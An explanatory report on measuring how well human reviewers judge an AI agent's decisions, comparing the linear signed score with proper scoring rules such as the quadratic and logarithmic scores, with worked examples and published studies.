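# Scoring how well people assess an AI agent's decisions: combining correctness with confidence

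## What is measured when a person judges an AI's decision

An AI agent is software that takes or recommends actions, such as rewriting code or approving a refund. Someone usually has to check those decisions, and the checker is surer of some judgements than of others. A signed score combines whether the person was right with how sure they were. A confident, correct judgement gets a large positive number, a confident mistake gets a large negative one, and an admitted guess gets zero. Much of the mathematics comes from weather forecasting and examinations. Research on how people rely on machines began in cockpits and control rooms, long before language models.

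Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to a team's shared code) meant to stop a billing program from charging some customers twice. A reviewer reads the change, runs the tests and is about 80 percent sure it is right. A week later, an auditor replays old invoices and finds that customers who pay in two currencies are still charged twice. The reviewer was fairly confident in a wrong judgment.

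### Four outcomes

The agent's change is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. The reviewer should accept a right change and reject a wrong one. Accepting a wrong change is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) build their analysis on these four outcomes in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, using "adhere" and "override" for accept and reject. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) applied much the same categories to 385 developers who accepted or rejected proposed code revisions, some correct and some not.

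Over-reliance and under-reliance need separate denominators. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) defines over-reliance as the number of wrong final decisions on wrong AI advice, divided by all the wrong advice. Under-reliance is the number of wrong final decisions on correct advice, divided by all the correct advice. Suppose a reviewer sees 80 sound changes and 20 faulty ones, blocks 8 of the sound changes and approves 6 of the faulty ones. Under-reliance is 10 percent and over-reliance is 30 percent. Overall accuracy is 86 percent, which looks good even though the reviewer approved nearly a third of the faulty changes. Schoeffer and colleagues add that accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

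Some researchers think the grid is not enough, because when a reviewer has already sketched the same fix before seeing the agent's, accepting it shows agreement but not whether they relied on the agent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the grid alone. Another ten recorded the person's own answer first, then counted only the cases where either that answer or the AI's advice was right and the other was wrong. The remaining two measured how far the technology pulled people towards good or bad decisions. The grid alone seems to suit code review better, because a reviewer who opens a finished change usually hasn't written their own answer.

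### Trust, reliance and assessment

Trust is an attitude towards a system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a full understanding of the machine impractical. Reliance is what the person does, which here means merging the change or blocking it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance strictly as an action, such as a programmer accepting generated code with security holes despite knowing enough to do otherwise. An assessment is a verdict (such as "this is right") plus the person's confidence in it, and is distinct from both trust and reliance.

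A reviewer's trust in an agent, judgment of whether its change is correct, and decision to merge that change can easily differ. A reviewer who distrusts the agent may still merge its change when short of time. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. A reviewer may also block a change that they think is probably right. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about reviewing code from people and from AI. When some uncertainty remained, 19.4 percent said they would block approval of a human's change, and 43.9 percent said they would block an AI's. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the same remaining doubt can lead a reviewer to merge a person's change but block an AI's.

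According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but studies measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. Such a count does not distinguish a reviewer who checked and agreed from one who clicked "approve" without reading. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to outcome measures in general.

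*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how people judged an AI's decision separately from how they would respond to it. Its 210 participants looked at recorded exchanges in which a person tells an AI which puzzle piece to place. They rated how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece and how confident it seemed, and then chose what they would do next. When they had only the AI's default messages to go on, they accepted 78 percent of the wrong placements, and their judgements separated right placements from wrong ones no better than chance. The second result shows that they accepted wrong placements because they could not recognise them, rather than because they were recklessly accepting moves they believed to be wrong.

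A score that combines correctness with confidence measures how well a reviewer assesses an agent's decisions. It does not measure whether the reviewer likes or trusts the agent, and it is relevant to reliance only to the extent that the reviewer acts on the verdict.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 changes and get 80 verdicts right. The first reports 80 percent confidence in every verdict. The second reports 96 percent confidence in 50 verdicts, of which 48 are right, and 64 percent confidence in the other 50, of which 32 are right.

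Suppose the team lead has time to recheck half of each reviewer's verdicts. For the reviewer who always says 80 percent, the lead can only pick at random, so 50 rechecks will find about 10 of the 20 mistakes. For the other reviewer, the lead can recheck the 50 less confident verdicts and find 18 of the 20. Yet the two reviewers are equally accurate, and both give percentages that match how often they are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about machines, that constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding the likely errors.

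Real people can resemble the reviewer who gives the same number for everything. In an experiment in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Among those who saw no explanation, the average was 5.86 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.70 when it was incorrect. The difference was statistically detectable across the whole experiment, but too small to be of much use to a supervisor. The AI's certainty affected people's confidence more than the correctness of its advice did.

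In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of yes-or-no records. Following the AI is a small mistake at worst if it was about as likely to be right as the person, but a serious one if it was far less likely to be right, and a yes-or-no record marks both as "accepted". They propose grading decisions by the payoff lost. Asking people for their confidence is less complete, because it captures how the choice looked to them but not what was at stake, though it is easier. Even so, of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only 8 reported people's confidence in their final decisions, while 16 reported the accuracy of those decisions.

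### From a verdict to a number

Four quantities are enough to write the reviewer's judgement down.

The ground truth, *t*, is +1 if the agent's decision was right and −1 if it was not. Somebody has to establish this independently of the reviewer, as the auditor did with the invoices. If nobody can, the reviewer's judgment cannot be scored. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models now advise on life choices and ethical questions, which have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

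The verdict is the reviewer's yes or no. Its correctness, *y*, is +1 if it matches the ground truth and −1 if it does not. A reviewer who calls a faulty change faulty gets *y* = +1 even though the agent failed.

Confidence, *c*, runs from 0 for a guess to 1 for certainty. People usually think in percentages, which must be converted to this scale. A reviewer who thinks the verdict has probability *p* of being right would honestly report *c* = 2*p* − 1, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.6. Values of *p* below one half don't arise, because a reviewer who thinks a verdict is more likely wrong than right should choose the opposite verdict.

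Signed belief, *b*, combines a person's verdict and confidence into one number, from −1 (certain the agent is wrong) to +1 (certain it is right). "Right, 80 percent sure" is +0.6, and "wrong, 80 percent sure" is −0.6.

In the billing case the reviewer said "right" with *c* = 0.6, and the change was wrong. The verdict failed, so *y* = −1 and *y* × *c* = −0.6. Working from signed belief instead, *b* = +0.6 and *t* = −1, so *t* × *b* = −0.6, the same number. The two products always agree. Write the verdict as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". Then *y* is the verdict times *t*, and *b* is the verdict times *c*, so both products come to the verdict times *t* times *c*. This number is the linear signed score. At a fixed confidence of 0.6, the four outcomes look like this, assuming that the reviewer acts on the verdict:

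| Verdict | Agent's change | *t* | *y* | *b* | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "right" | right | +1 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | correct acceptance |
| "right" | wrong | −1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 | over-reliance |
| "wrong" | wrong | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | +0.6 | correct rejection |
| "wrong" | right | +1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | under-reliance |

### Confidence in what?

"How confident are you?" is an incomplete question, and experimenters complete it in different ways.

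Some measures concern the person's own answer. *Are You Really Sure?* compares people's confidence in their own predictions with how accurate those predictions are. The rationale is that people need a fair idea of their own ability before they can decide when to defer, as Cheatle and Banks (2026) state directly in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* These scores describe self-knowledge and can be collected without the agent.

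Poelitz and colleagues asked people how likely it was that the AI had picked the right piece. The billing reviewer faces the same kind of question, which is also the one that *t* and *b* describe. Poelitz and colleagues also asked how confident the AI seemed, but that rating measures how people perceived the AI's manner, and nobody should multiply it by the correctness of the person's verdict.

Other experimenters ask about the final decision that a person and an AI reach together. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measures this separately from self-confidence, by averaging people's confidence in the final decision after the AI has advised them. When only two answers are possible, asking about the final decision does no harm, because it is right exactly when the person was right to accept or override the AI. With more than two answers, a person can correctly reject the AI's answer to a puzzle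 and then pick another wrong one. High confidence would then deserve a penalty if it was about the final answer, but a reward if it was about the verdict on the AI's answer.

The object of a confidence rating can also change within a single experiment. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 at three points: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy went from 37.0 to 49.8 to 48.8 percent, and confidence from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81. The first rating is about the person's own answer, while the later two are about an answer reached with the AI's input. The rise in confidence between the last two ratings is therefore the cleaner finding, because both concern the same kind of answer and people became more confident without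 solving more puzzles correctly.

### What "calibrated reliance" means

Cohen and colleagues use "calibrated reliance" to mean that people follow the AI's correct predictions and override its wrong ones, and they report a rate for each. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, uses "appropriate reliance" for a similar pair of rates. In that paper, "calibration" means that a lawyer's confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do. A lawyer's confidence could match the tool's overall ability even if the lawyer doesn't know which citation in a brief is false.

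*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence warrants. Months of satisfactory use raise actual reliance faster than warranted reliance. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes "reliance calibration" as the skill of adjusting the weight given to human and AI contributions to match the evidence about each.

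*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which tests reliance by language models, defines calibrated reliance as choosing the action (delegating, checking or helping, for example) with the lowest expected total cost over the rest of the task. This can contradict the definition by action. Suppose the billing change had been right, a bad merge would have cost $50,000, and blocking the change cost $500 in delay. At 80 percent confidence in the change, merging carries an expected loss of $10,000, so blocking is the sensible choice, but on the grid it counts as under-reliance.

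Guo and colleagues also find a contradiction in the usual definition. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by splitting the loss in two. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely when the two disagree, and the other from following it in the wrong cases.

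None of these definitions multiplies correctness by confidence. From here on, "calibrated reliance" describes how a reviewer assesses decisions, and it means that the reviewer's confidence in each verdict rises and falls with the chance that the verdict is right. About 80 of every 100 verdicts given at 80 percent confidence should be right, and verdicts that are less likely to be right should get lower confidence. Whether to merge a change at 80 percent is a separate decision that depends on how much a double charge would cost.

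## Multiplying correctness by confidence: the linear signed score

The billing reviewer's −0.6 came from a single verdict, and even a careful reviewer can be unlucky once. To know how well someone assesses an agent, a team lead needs the average over many verdicts:

*S* = (*y*₁*c*₁ + *y*₂*c*₂ + … + *y*ₙ*c*ₙ) / *n*

Here *y* and *c* are the correctness and confidence of each verdict, and *n* is the number of verdicts. The average runs from −1 (always certain, always wrong) to +1 (always certain, always right). An average of 0 is ambiguous. A reviewer who admits to guessing every time gets 0, but so does one who is certain every time and right half the time.

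### Studies that report this product

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) call this product the "Reliable Confidence Score" in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Each participant in their study had a list of prices for travel time (such as $1 per second), collisions and intrusions on private areas. Participants judged whether a delivery robot's proposed route through a building was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the participant's priorities in half the scenarios and with different ones in the other half.

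Participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which the researchers coded from 0 to 4. The score was the rating itself for a right answer and its negative for a wrong one, so scores ranged from −4 to +4. Dividing the score by 4 gives *y* × *c*.

About half of the 99 participants also saw explanations that compared the route with alternatives the robot had rejected. These explanations raised the average score by 1.72 points, or 0.43 on the scale from −1 to +1. When the robot had the wrong priorities, people judged its routes less accurately but were just as confident, and the score fell by 1.10 points. For participants without explanations, the published coefficients give an average of −0.24 on those routes, lower than they would have scored by admitting that they were guessing.

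*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) uses the same product and reports its average as "correct confidence". Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a photo showed, by moving a pointer along a scale between the two answers. They then saw an AI's advice and could move the pointer again. The formula multiplies the pointer's position, from −1 to 1, by +1 or −1 depending on which end was correct. The confidence is in the person's own answer, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues asked about the robot's plan.

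*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) uses a coarser version without a confidence rating. People gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer from a question-answering system, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer. This is *t* × *b* with signed belief limited to 0 or 1. Rejecting a wrong answer only avoids a loss, while the linear score credits a correct rejection as much as a correct acceptance.

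### A rating or a slider

Sukkerd and colleagues collected the verdict and the confidence as two answers, but people can give both at once with a slider. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would fall or rise over three days. They answered on a slider from −100 (decrease) to 100 (increase), where the sign gave the prediction and the distance from zero gave the confidence.

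Takayanagi and colleagues analysed the two parts separately. A researcher could get the linear score from such data by dividing each slider value by 100 and reversing its sign whenever the price fell. For a reviewer assessing an agent, the ends of the slider should be labelled "certainly wrong" and "certainly right", so that the slider records signed belief directly.

A person who leaves a slider at exactly 0 scores 0, which is fair, but has given no verdict, so the answer is neither right nor wrong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), where people judged whether statements were truthful, every slider ran from −50 to +50 and started at 0, so an inattentive participant who never touched it would look the same as an undecided one. A separate yes-or-no question makes even someone who is guessing pick a side. That probably suits code review better, since the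 reviewer must approve or block the change anyway.

### Turning answers into numbers

The scale has to put a guess at 0 so that guesses add nothing to the score. Multiplying *y* by the stated probability without converting it first would count a guess as 0.5 and certainty as 1, so every guess would add or subtract half a point depending on luck. Ten guesses should average 0, but the standard deviation of that average is about 0.16, which is enough to change the order of two similar reviewers.

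Multiplying *y* by the raw percentage *p* also changes what the score measures. Since *p* = (1 + *c*)/2, the product is half of *y* plus half of *y* × *c*, an even mixture of right-or-wrong marking and the linear score. Differences in confidence therefore count for half as much as they would in the linear score alone.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures confidence from 0 ("purely guessing") to 100 ("totally certain"), which correctly places zero at guessing. But its participants chose among four colours, so a pure guess would be right only 25 percent of the time. The conversion *c* = 2*p* − 1 doesn't work there because it assumes that a guess is right 50 percent of the time, as it is for yes-or-no verdicts.

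A confidence rating from 1 to 5 has no zero unless the researcher adds one. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet either on a robot completing a task or on a coin toss, and to rate their confidence in the bet. They multiplied the rating by +1 for the robot or −1 for the coin and called the result "signed confidence". It measures belief about the robot, and they did not score it against what the robot then did. Someone who is "not at all confident" still scores +1 or −1, so switching from the coin to the robot with no confidence in either bet changes the score by two points, while every other step on the scale changes it by one.

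That probably does little harm when the aim is to track how opinion shifts after a robot fails, as it was for Violette and colleagues. But if the ratings were multiplied by correctness, each unsure bet would add or subtract a fifth of the maximum score. Subtracting 1 from every rating first removes this noise and gives the 0-to-4 coding that Sukkerd and colleagues used.

Even then, the coding assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. It turns the five ratings into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which treats a rating of 4 as 87.5 percent sure. Suppose one reviewer rates all ten verdicts 4 and gets seven right, for an average of 0.30. Another gives a 5 to three correct verdicts and a 1 to the other seven, and also averages 0.30. If people who tick 4 are typically 80 percent sure, the first reviewer's average should be 0.24, and if they are typically 95 percent sure, it should be 0.36. Which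 reviewer scores higher therefore depends on a guess about how sure people are when they tick 4. Asking for a percentage avoids this, as long as people can use percentages sensibly.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each judge ten changes, and each gets seven verdicts right. Reviewer A reports confidence of 0.9 on five verdicts, all of them right, and 0.2 on the other five, of which two are right. Reviewer B reports 0.9 on everything. Reviewer C reports 0.4 on everything, which means being 70 percent sure, so C is exactly calibrated.

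A's total is 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.2 = 4.3, for an average of 0.43. B averages 0.9 × (7 − 3)/10 = 0.36, and C averages 0.4 × (7 − 3)/10 = 0.16.

It makes sense for A to come first, because all three of A's mistakes are among the five low-confidence verdicts, so a team lead would know where to look. Giving C less than half of B's score is harder to defend. Neither can point to the likely mistakes, but C knows how often to expect one, while B claims to be 95 percent sure and is right 70 percent of the time.

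### What raises the average

Splitting the average into two parts explains this ranking. Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are right, *m* the mean confidence over all verdicts, and *g* the gap between mean confidence when right and mean confidence when wrong. Right verdicts add their confidence and wrong verdicts subtract theirs, so

*S* = *a* × (mean confidence when right) − (1 − *a*) × (mean confidence when wrong).

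The two means differ by *g*, and weighted by how often each case occurs they must average to *m*. Mean confidence when right is therefore *m* + (1 − *a*)*g*, and when wrong it is *m* − *ag*. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

*S* = (2*a* − 1) × *m* + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × *g*.

The first term is accuracy relative to the 50 percent expected from guessing, multiplied by average confidence. The second depends on separation, which is how much more confident the person is in right verdicts than in wrong ones. A's mean confidence is 0.55 overall, 0.7 when right and 0.2 when wrong, so A's score is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.22 + 0.21.

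| Reviewer | Mean confidence | Gap | Accuracy term | Separation term | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

B scores higher than C even though they are equally accurate. The whole difference comes from the accuracy term, which grows with confidence. Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise that term by feeling more confident, without learning anything.

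Separation helps a team lead choose which verdicts to recheck, but it counts for less in the score as reviewers get better. Its weight, 2*a*(1 − *a*), is 0.5 when half the verdicts are right and 0.095 when 95 percent are. Suppose two reviewers each get 95 of 100 verdicts right. One is certain of those 95 and reports a pure guess on each of the 5 mistakes, and scores 0.95. The other is certain of all 100 and scores 0.90. The scores differ by only 0.05, even though only the first reviewer's confidence ratings show which verdicts to recheck.

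The accuracy term also barely reflects overconfidence when accuracy is close to one half. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised confidence from 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 but did not raise accuracy. At the participants' final accuracy of 48.8 percent, 2*a* − 1 is −0.024, so the extra confidence would lower the accuracy term by only about 0.001. The problem is obvious in the published results because Cohen and colleagues reported accuracy and confidence separately.

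### Why exaggeration pays

A scoring rule is proper if people can expect their highest score by reporting their true probability. The linear score is improper, and the proof is short. Someone whose verdict has probability *p* of being right gains *c* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score is

*pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = (2*p* − 1)*c*.

For a given *p*, the expected score is a straight line in *c*. If *p* is above one half, the line slopes upwards, so the best report is always *c* = 1, however weak the person's reasons are. For someone who is 70 percent sure, the honest report of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.16, while claiming certainty has an expected score of 0.4. The gain from exaggerating is greatest at 75 percent sure, where claiming certainty raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5. At exactly 50 percent, the line is flat and every report has the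 same expected score.

If every reviewer worked this out, they would always report certainty. The average score would then equal 2*a* − 1, which is accuracy on a different scale, and the confidence ratings would add no information. Doubling the score and subtracting the square of the confidence, to give 2*yc* − *c*², removes the incentive to overstate confidence.

### Is ignorance of the formula a defence?

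The linear score still has advantages. A team lead can explain it in a sentence. No verdict can score below −1, so a single bad verdict can't outweigh a hundred good ones. The score also penalises over-reliance and under-reliance equally, although a reviewer who approves everything will do well if the agent is usually right.

A defender could add that the proof matters only if reviewers know the formula, because those who don't can't adjust their reported confidence to raise their score.

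In practice, participants often know how they are scored. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, paid a bonus based on people's average judgements and explained the calculation in the instructions. In the 2022 study, Vodrahalli and colleagues computed the bonus from the linear score of people's first answers, before any advice. An average below 0.3 earned nothing, and a higher one earned 0.3 times the average. In the earlier data for the city-identification task, people were right 70.7 percent of the time before advice. Someone that accurate who honestly reported 0.41 on every photo would average 0.17 and get no bonus, but claiming certainty on every photo would raise the average to 0.41 and earn one.

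People in the 2022 study do seem to have reported too much confidence. In one group judging paintings, 69.0 percent of first answers were right and the average score was 0.33. If the group were calibrated, its mean confidence would be 2*a* − 1, here 0.38, and its average score would equal the mean of the squared confidences. That mean could reach 0.33 only if nearly every answer was either close to certain or close to a pure guess, which seems unlikely because the researchers chose paintings that varied in difficulty. We can't tell from these figures whether people reported high confidence for the sake of the bonus or really felt that sure.

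The difference doesn't affect the ranking of B over C, because the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's motives. B may sincerely feel 95 percent sure every time and still score 0.36 to C's 0.16. Keeping the formula secret prevents strategic exaggeration, but the score still rewards sincere overconfidence, which a measure of calibrated reliance ought to detect.

Secrecy also doesn't stop someone else from raising the score. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied how well people predict an agent's next move. They agree that marking predictions only as right or wrong is too coarse, especially when the agent has 36 moves to choose from. But they object that the extra detail in a confidence scale comes from the participant's certainty rather than from the agent. They prefer to give partial credit based on how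 the agent itself valued the predicted move. A person's certainty is useful for a reviewer's yes-or-no verdict because it affects what gets rechecked. The objection still matters, though, because anything that makes people surer can change the score without improving their understanding of the agent.

In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues altered an AI's advice so that it looked more confident than its accuracy justified, and tested it on people in Britain. On the cities task, final accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than with unaltered advice, and the average linear score was 0.140 higher. The accuracy gain accounts for at most 2 × 0.017 = 0.034 of that increase, even if people were fully confident. At least three quarters of the increase must therefore have come from higher confidence overall or a larger gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but these two effects can't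 be separated using the published averages.

Vodrahalli and colleagues present the result as an improvement in joint performance, but they warn that the altered advice can mislead people and that the method isn't ready for practical use. A team that compares two review tools by the linear score alone could easily choose the one that makes its reviewers overconfident. The score is safer for comparing tools when it is reported with accuracy, mean confidence and the gap between them, and it is a poor basis for ranking or paying reviewers.

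## Making honest confidence pay: proper scoring rules

The linear score rewards exaggeration. The quadratic signed score corrects this by doubling it and charging for the square of the confidence:

*Q* = 2*yc* − *c*²

An admitted guess still scores 0 and a certain, correct verdict still scores 1, but a certain, wrong verdict scores −3. The billing reviewer, who was 80 percent sure that a faulty change was correct, scores −1.56 instead of −0.6.

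To find the best report, take a verdict with probability *p* of being right. Its correctness *y* averages 2*p* − 1, so the expected score is

2(2*p* − 1)*c* − *c*² = (2*p* − 1)² − (*c* − (2*p* − 1))².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when the reported confidence is honest, meaning *c* = 2*p* − 1, and any other report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from the honest one. Someone who is 70 percent sure expects a score of 0.16 from an honest report of 0.4, and −0.20 from claiming certainty. Small departures have little effect. Saying 75 percent (*c* = 0.5) instead of 70 lowers the expected score by only 0.01.

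*Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding's chapter for a forecasting course, describes the quadratic rule in much the same way, as a naive linear payoff with a "quadratic punishment" added. The rule is also the Brier score on a different scale. A reviewer with confidence *c* gives the verdict a probability of (1 + *c*)/2, and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, is (1 + *y*)/2. The difference between them is (*c* − *y*)/2. Since *y*² is always 1, the square of that difference, which is the Brier score, is (1 − 2*yc* + *c*²)/4. Subtracting four times this score from 1 gives the quadratic rule, 2*yc* − *c*².

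The quadratic signed score equals 1 minus four times the Brier score. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* explains that rescaling a score or adding a constant doesn't change which report is best. The conversion makes higher numbers better and puts a guess at 0, so a published Brier score of 0.25, which someone gets by always saying 50 percent, becomes 0.

### The three reviewers again

Reviewers A, B and C each got seven of ten verdicts right. A was 95 percent sure of five verdicts and 60 percent sure of the other five, B was always 95 percent sure, and C was always 70 percent sure.

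| Reviewer | Twice the linear average | Mean squared confidence | Quadratic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.425 | 0.435 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A stays first, but B and C change places. B even falls below a reviewer who admits to guessing every time.

B is right 70 percent of the time and a guesser only half the time, yet B scores worse because the score applies to the verdict and the percentage together. A team lead who used only B's verdicts would do better than with the guesser's, but one who trusted B's "95 percent" would skip checks that B's work needs.

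### What makes a rule proper

Under a proper rule, nobody can expect to score higher by reporting dishonestly, though some dishonest reports may have the same expected score as the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. They trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

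Plain right-or-wrong marking is proper but not strictly proper, because assessors get the same score whether they report their confidence honestly or overstate it. The quadratic score is strictly proper. The linear score is not proper, and Gneiting and Raftery reject a version of it for forecasts of continuous quantities "despite its intuitive appeal".

C beats B under every strictly proper rule, and this follows from the definition alone. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, compares two people who forecast the same series of events. One states the true probability every time and the other states a different one. Under any strictly proper rule, the first must do better in the long run. The same applies to B and C, because both are right 70 percent of the time and each states one confidence level throughout, but only C's matches that rate.

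There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and each comes from a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards. Savage gave the best-known form of this result in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it from McCarthy's 1956 version to Gneiting and Raftery's fully general theorem.

The result is easier to see on a graph with the true probability that a verdict is right on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis. For a fixed report, such as 80 percent, the expected score is a straight line. Under the quadratic rule, this line rises from −1.56, the score for a wrong verdict, at probability 0 to 0.84, the score for a right verdict, at probability 1.

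Every other report has its own line. Somebody who knows the true probability can choose the report whose line is highest at that probability. Under a proper rule, the highest line at 80 percent is the line for the report "80 percent", and the same holds for every other probability. The highest points form a curve, and each line touches that curve at its own probability without crossing it. Each line is therefore a tangent, and the curve is convex because it never falls below any of its tangents.

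The construction also runs backwards, which is how to invent a rule. Draw any smooth convex curve *G*, draw its tangent at the stated probability *q*, and read off the heights at the two edges:

score if right = *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × slope

score if wrong = *G*(*q*) − *q* × slope

For the quadratic score, the curve is (2*p* − 1)². At 80 percent its height is 0.36 and its slope is 2.4, so the two scores are 0.36 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.84 and 0.36 − 0.8 × 2.4 = −1.56, as before. If someone states 80 percent but believes 70, their expected score is the height at 70 of the tangent drawn at 80. The tangent lies below the curve there, and the gap is how much expected score they lose by misreporting. If the curve has no straight stretches, every false report lowers the expected score and the rule is strictly proper.

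The same graph shows that the linear score rewards overconfidence. All its lines cross at 50 percent, and the steepest line, for certainty, is the highest everywhere to the right of that point.

### Why a confident error must cost more

Under the linear score, a confident correct judgment gains exactly as many points as an equally confident wrong one loses. This symmetry is appealing, but no strictly proper scoring rule can have it.

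Write *R*(*c*) for the score of a right verdict at confidence *c*, and *W*(*c*) for the score of a wrong one. Consider a reviewer who has no idea, so that the verdict has a 50 percent chance of being right. Whatever confidence this reviewer reports, the expected score is half of *R*(*c*) + *W*(*c*). The honest report is 0, and strict propriety means that it beats all others:

*R*(*c*) + *W*(*c*) < *R*(0) + *W*(0) for every *c* above 0.

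If an admitted guess scores 0 on average, the right-hand side is 0, so the penalty for a wrong verdict must exceed the reward for a right one at every confidence level above a guess.

A symmetric rule, where *W*(*c*) is always −*R*(*c*), can be proper but not strictly proper, and only if the score doesn't depend on confidence. The expected score is (2*p* − 1) × *R*(*c*), so everyone who is more than 50 percent sure prefers the report with the largest *R*. Honesty can be best for all of them only if *R* is the same at every confidence level, which reduces the rule to right-or-wrong marking.

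The surer a person is, the faster the penalty for being wrong must grow relative to the reward for being right. At the stated confidence that maximizes the expected score, a tiny increase in confidence doesn't change that score, so the extra reward times *p* must equal the extra penalty times 1 − *p*. The penalty must therefore grow *p*/(1 − *p*) times as fast as the reward, which is 4 times as fast at 80 percent, 19 times at 95 and 99 times at 99. This ratio is the odds that the verdict is right, and it is the same for every smooth, strictly proper rule.

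A designer can still choose how fast the reward grows with confidence. If the reward levels off near certainty, the penalty can stay finite. The quadratic reward levels off in this way, rising from 0.99 at 95 percent confidence to 0.9996 at 99 percent. If the reward keeps rising at a steady rate, the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches certainty.

### The logarithmic score

The best-known rule with an unlimited penalty is the logarithmic score. In signed form it is

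1 + log₂(probability given to the truth).

A reviewer who is 80 percent sure of a verdict gives the truth a probability of 0.8 if the verdict is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. A reviewer who is certain and right scores 1, and one who is only guessing scores 0. In this report's notation, the formula simplifies to log₂(1 + *yc*).

Zhang and Ding show that the logarithmic and quadratic rules are closely related. Let *f*(*x*) be the score for having given the truth a probability of *x*, and let *f*′ be the slope of *f*. Honestly reporting a probability of *p* can maximize the expected score only if *p* × *f*′(*p*) equals (1 − *p*) × *f*′(1 − *p*). Setting *f*′(*x*) = 1/*x* makes both sides 1 and gives the logarithmic rule. Setting *f*′(*x*) = 1 − *x* makes both sides *p*(1 − *p*) and gives the quadratic rule.

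Sports forecasters were early users. In 1995 the computer scientist Dowe launched a football-tipping competition with an information-theoretic score, and it was still running 21 years later, according to Monash University's *Footy tipping for fence sitters*. Matter of Stats' *Is That A Good Probability Score?* uses the signed formula above for team predictions. A 70 percent tip scores about 0.49 if the team wins and −0.74 if it loses.

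The table gives the score for a right verdict, then the score for a wrong one.

| Stated probability | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 / −0.20 | 0.36 / −0.44 | 0.26 / −0.32 |
| 80% | 0.60 / −0.60 | 0.84 / −1.56 | 0.68 / −1.32 |
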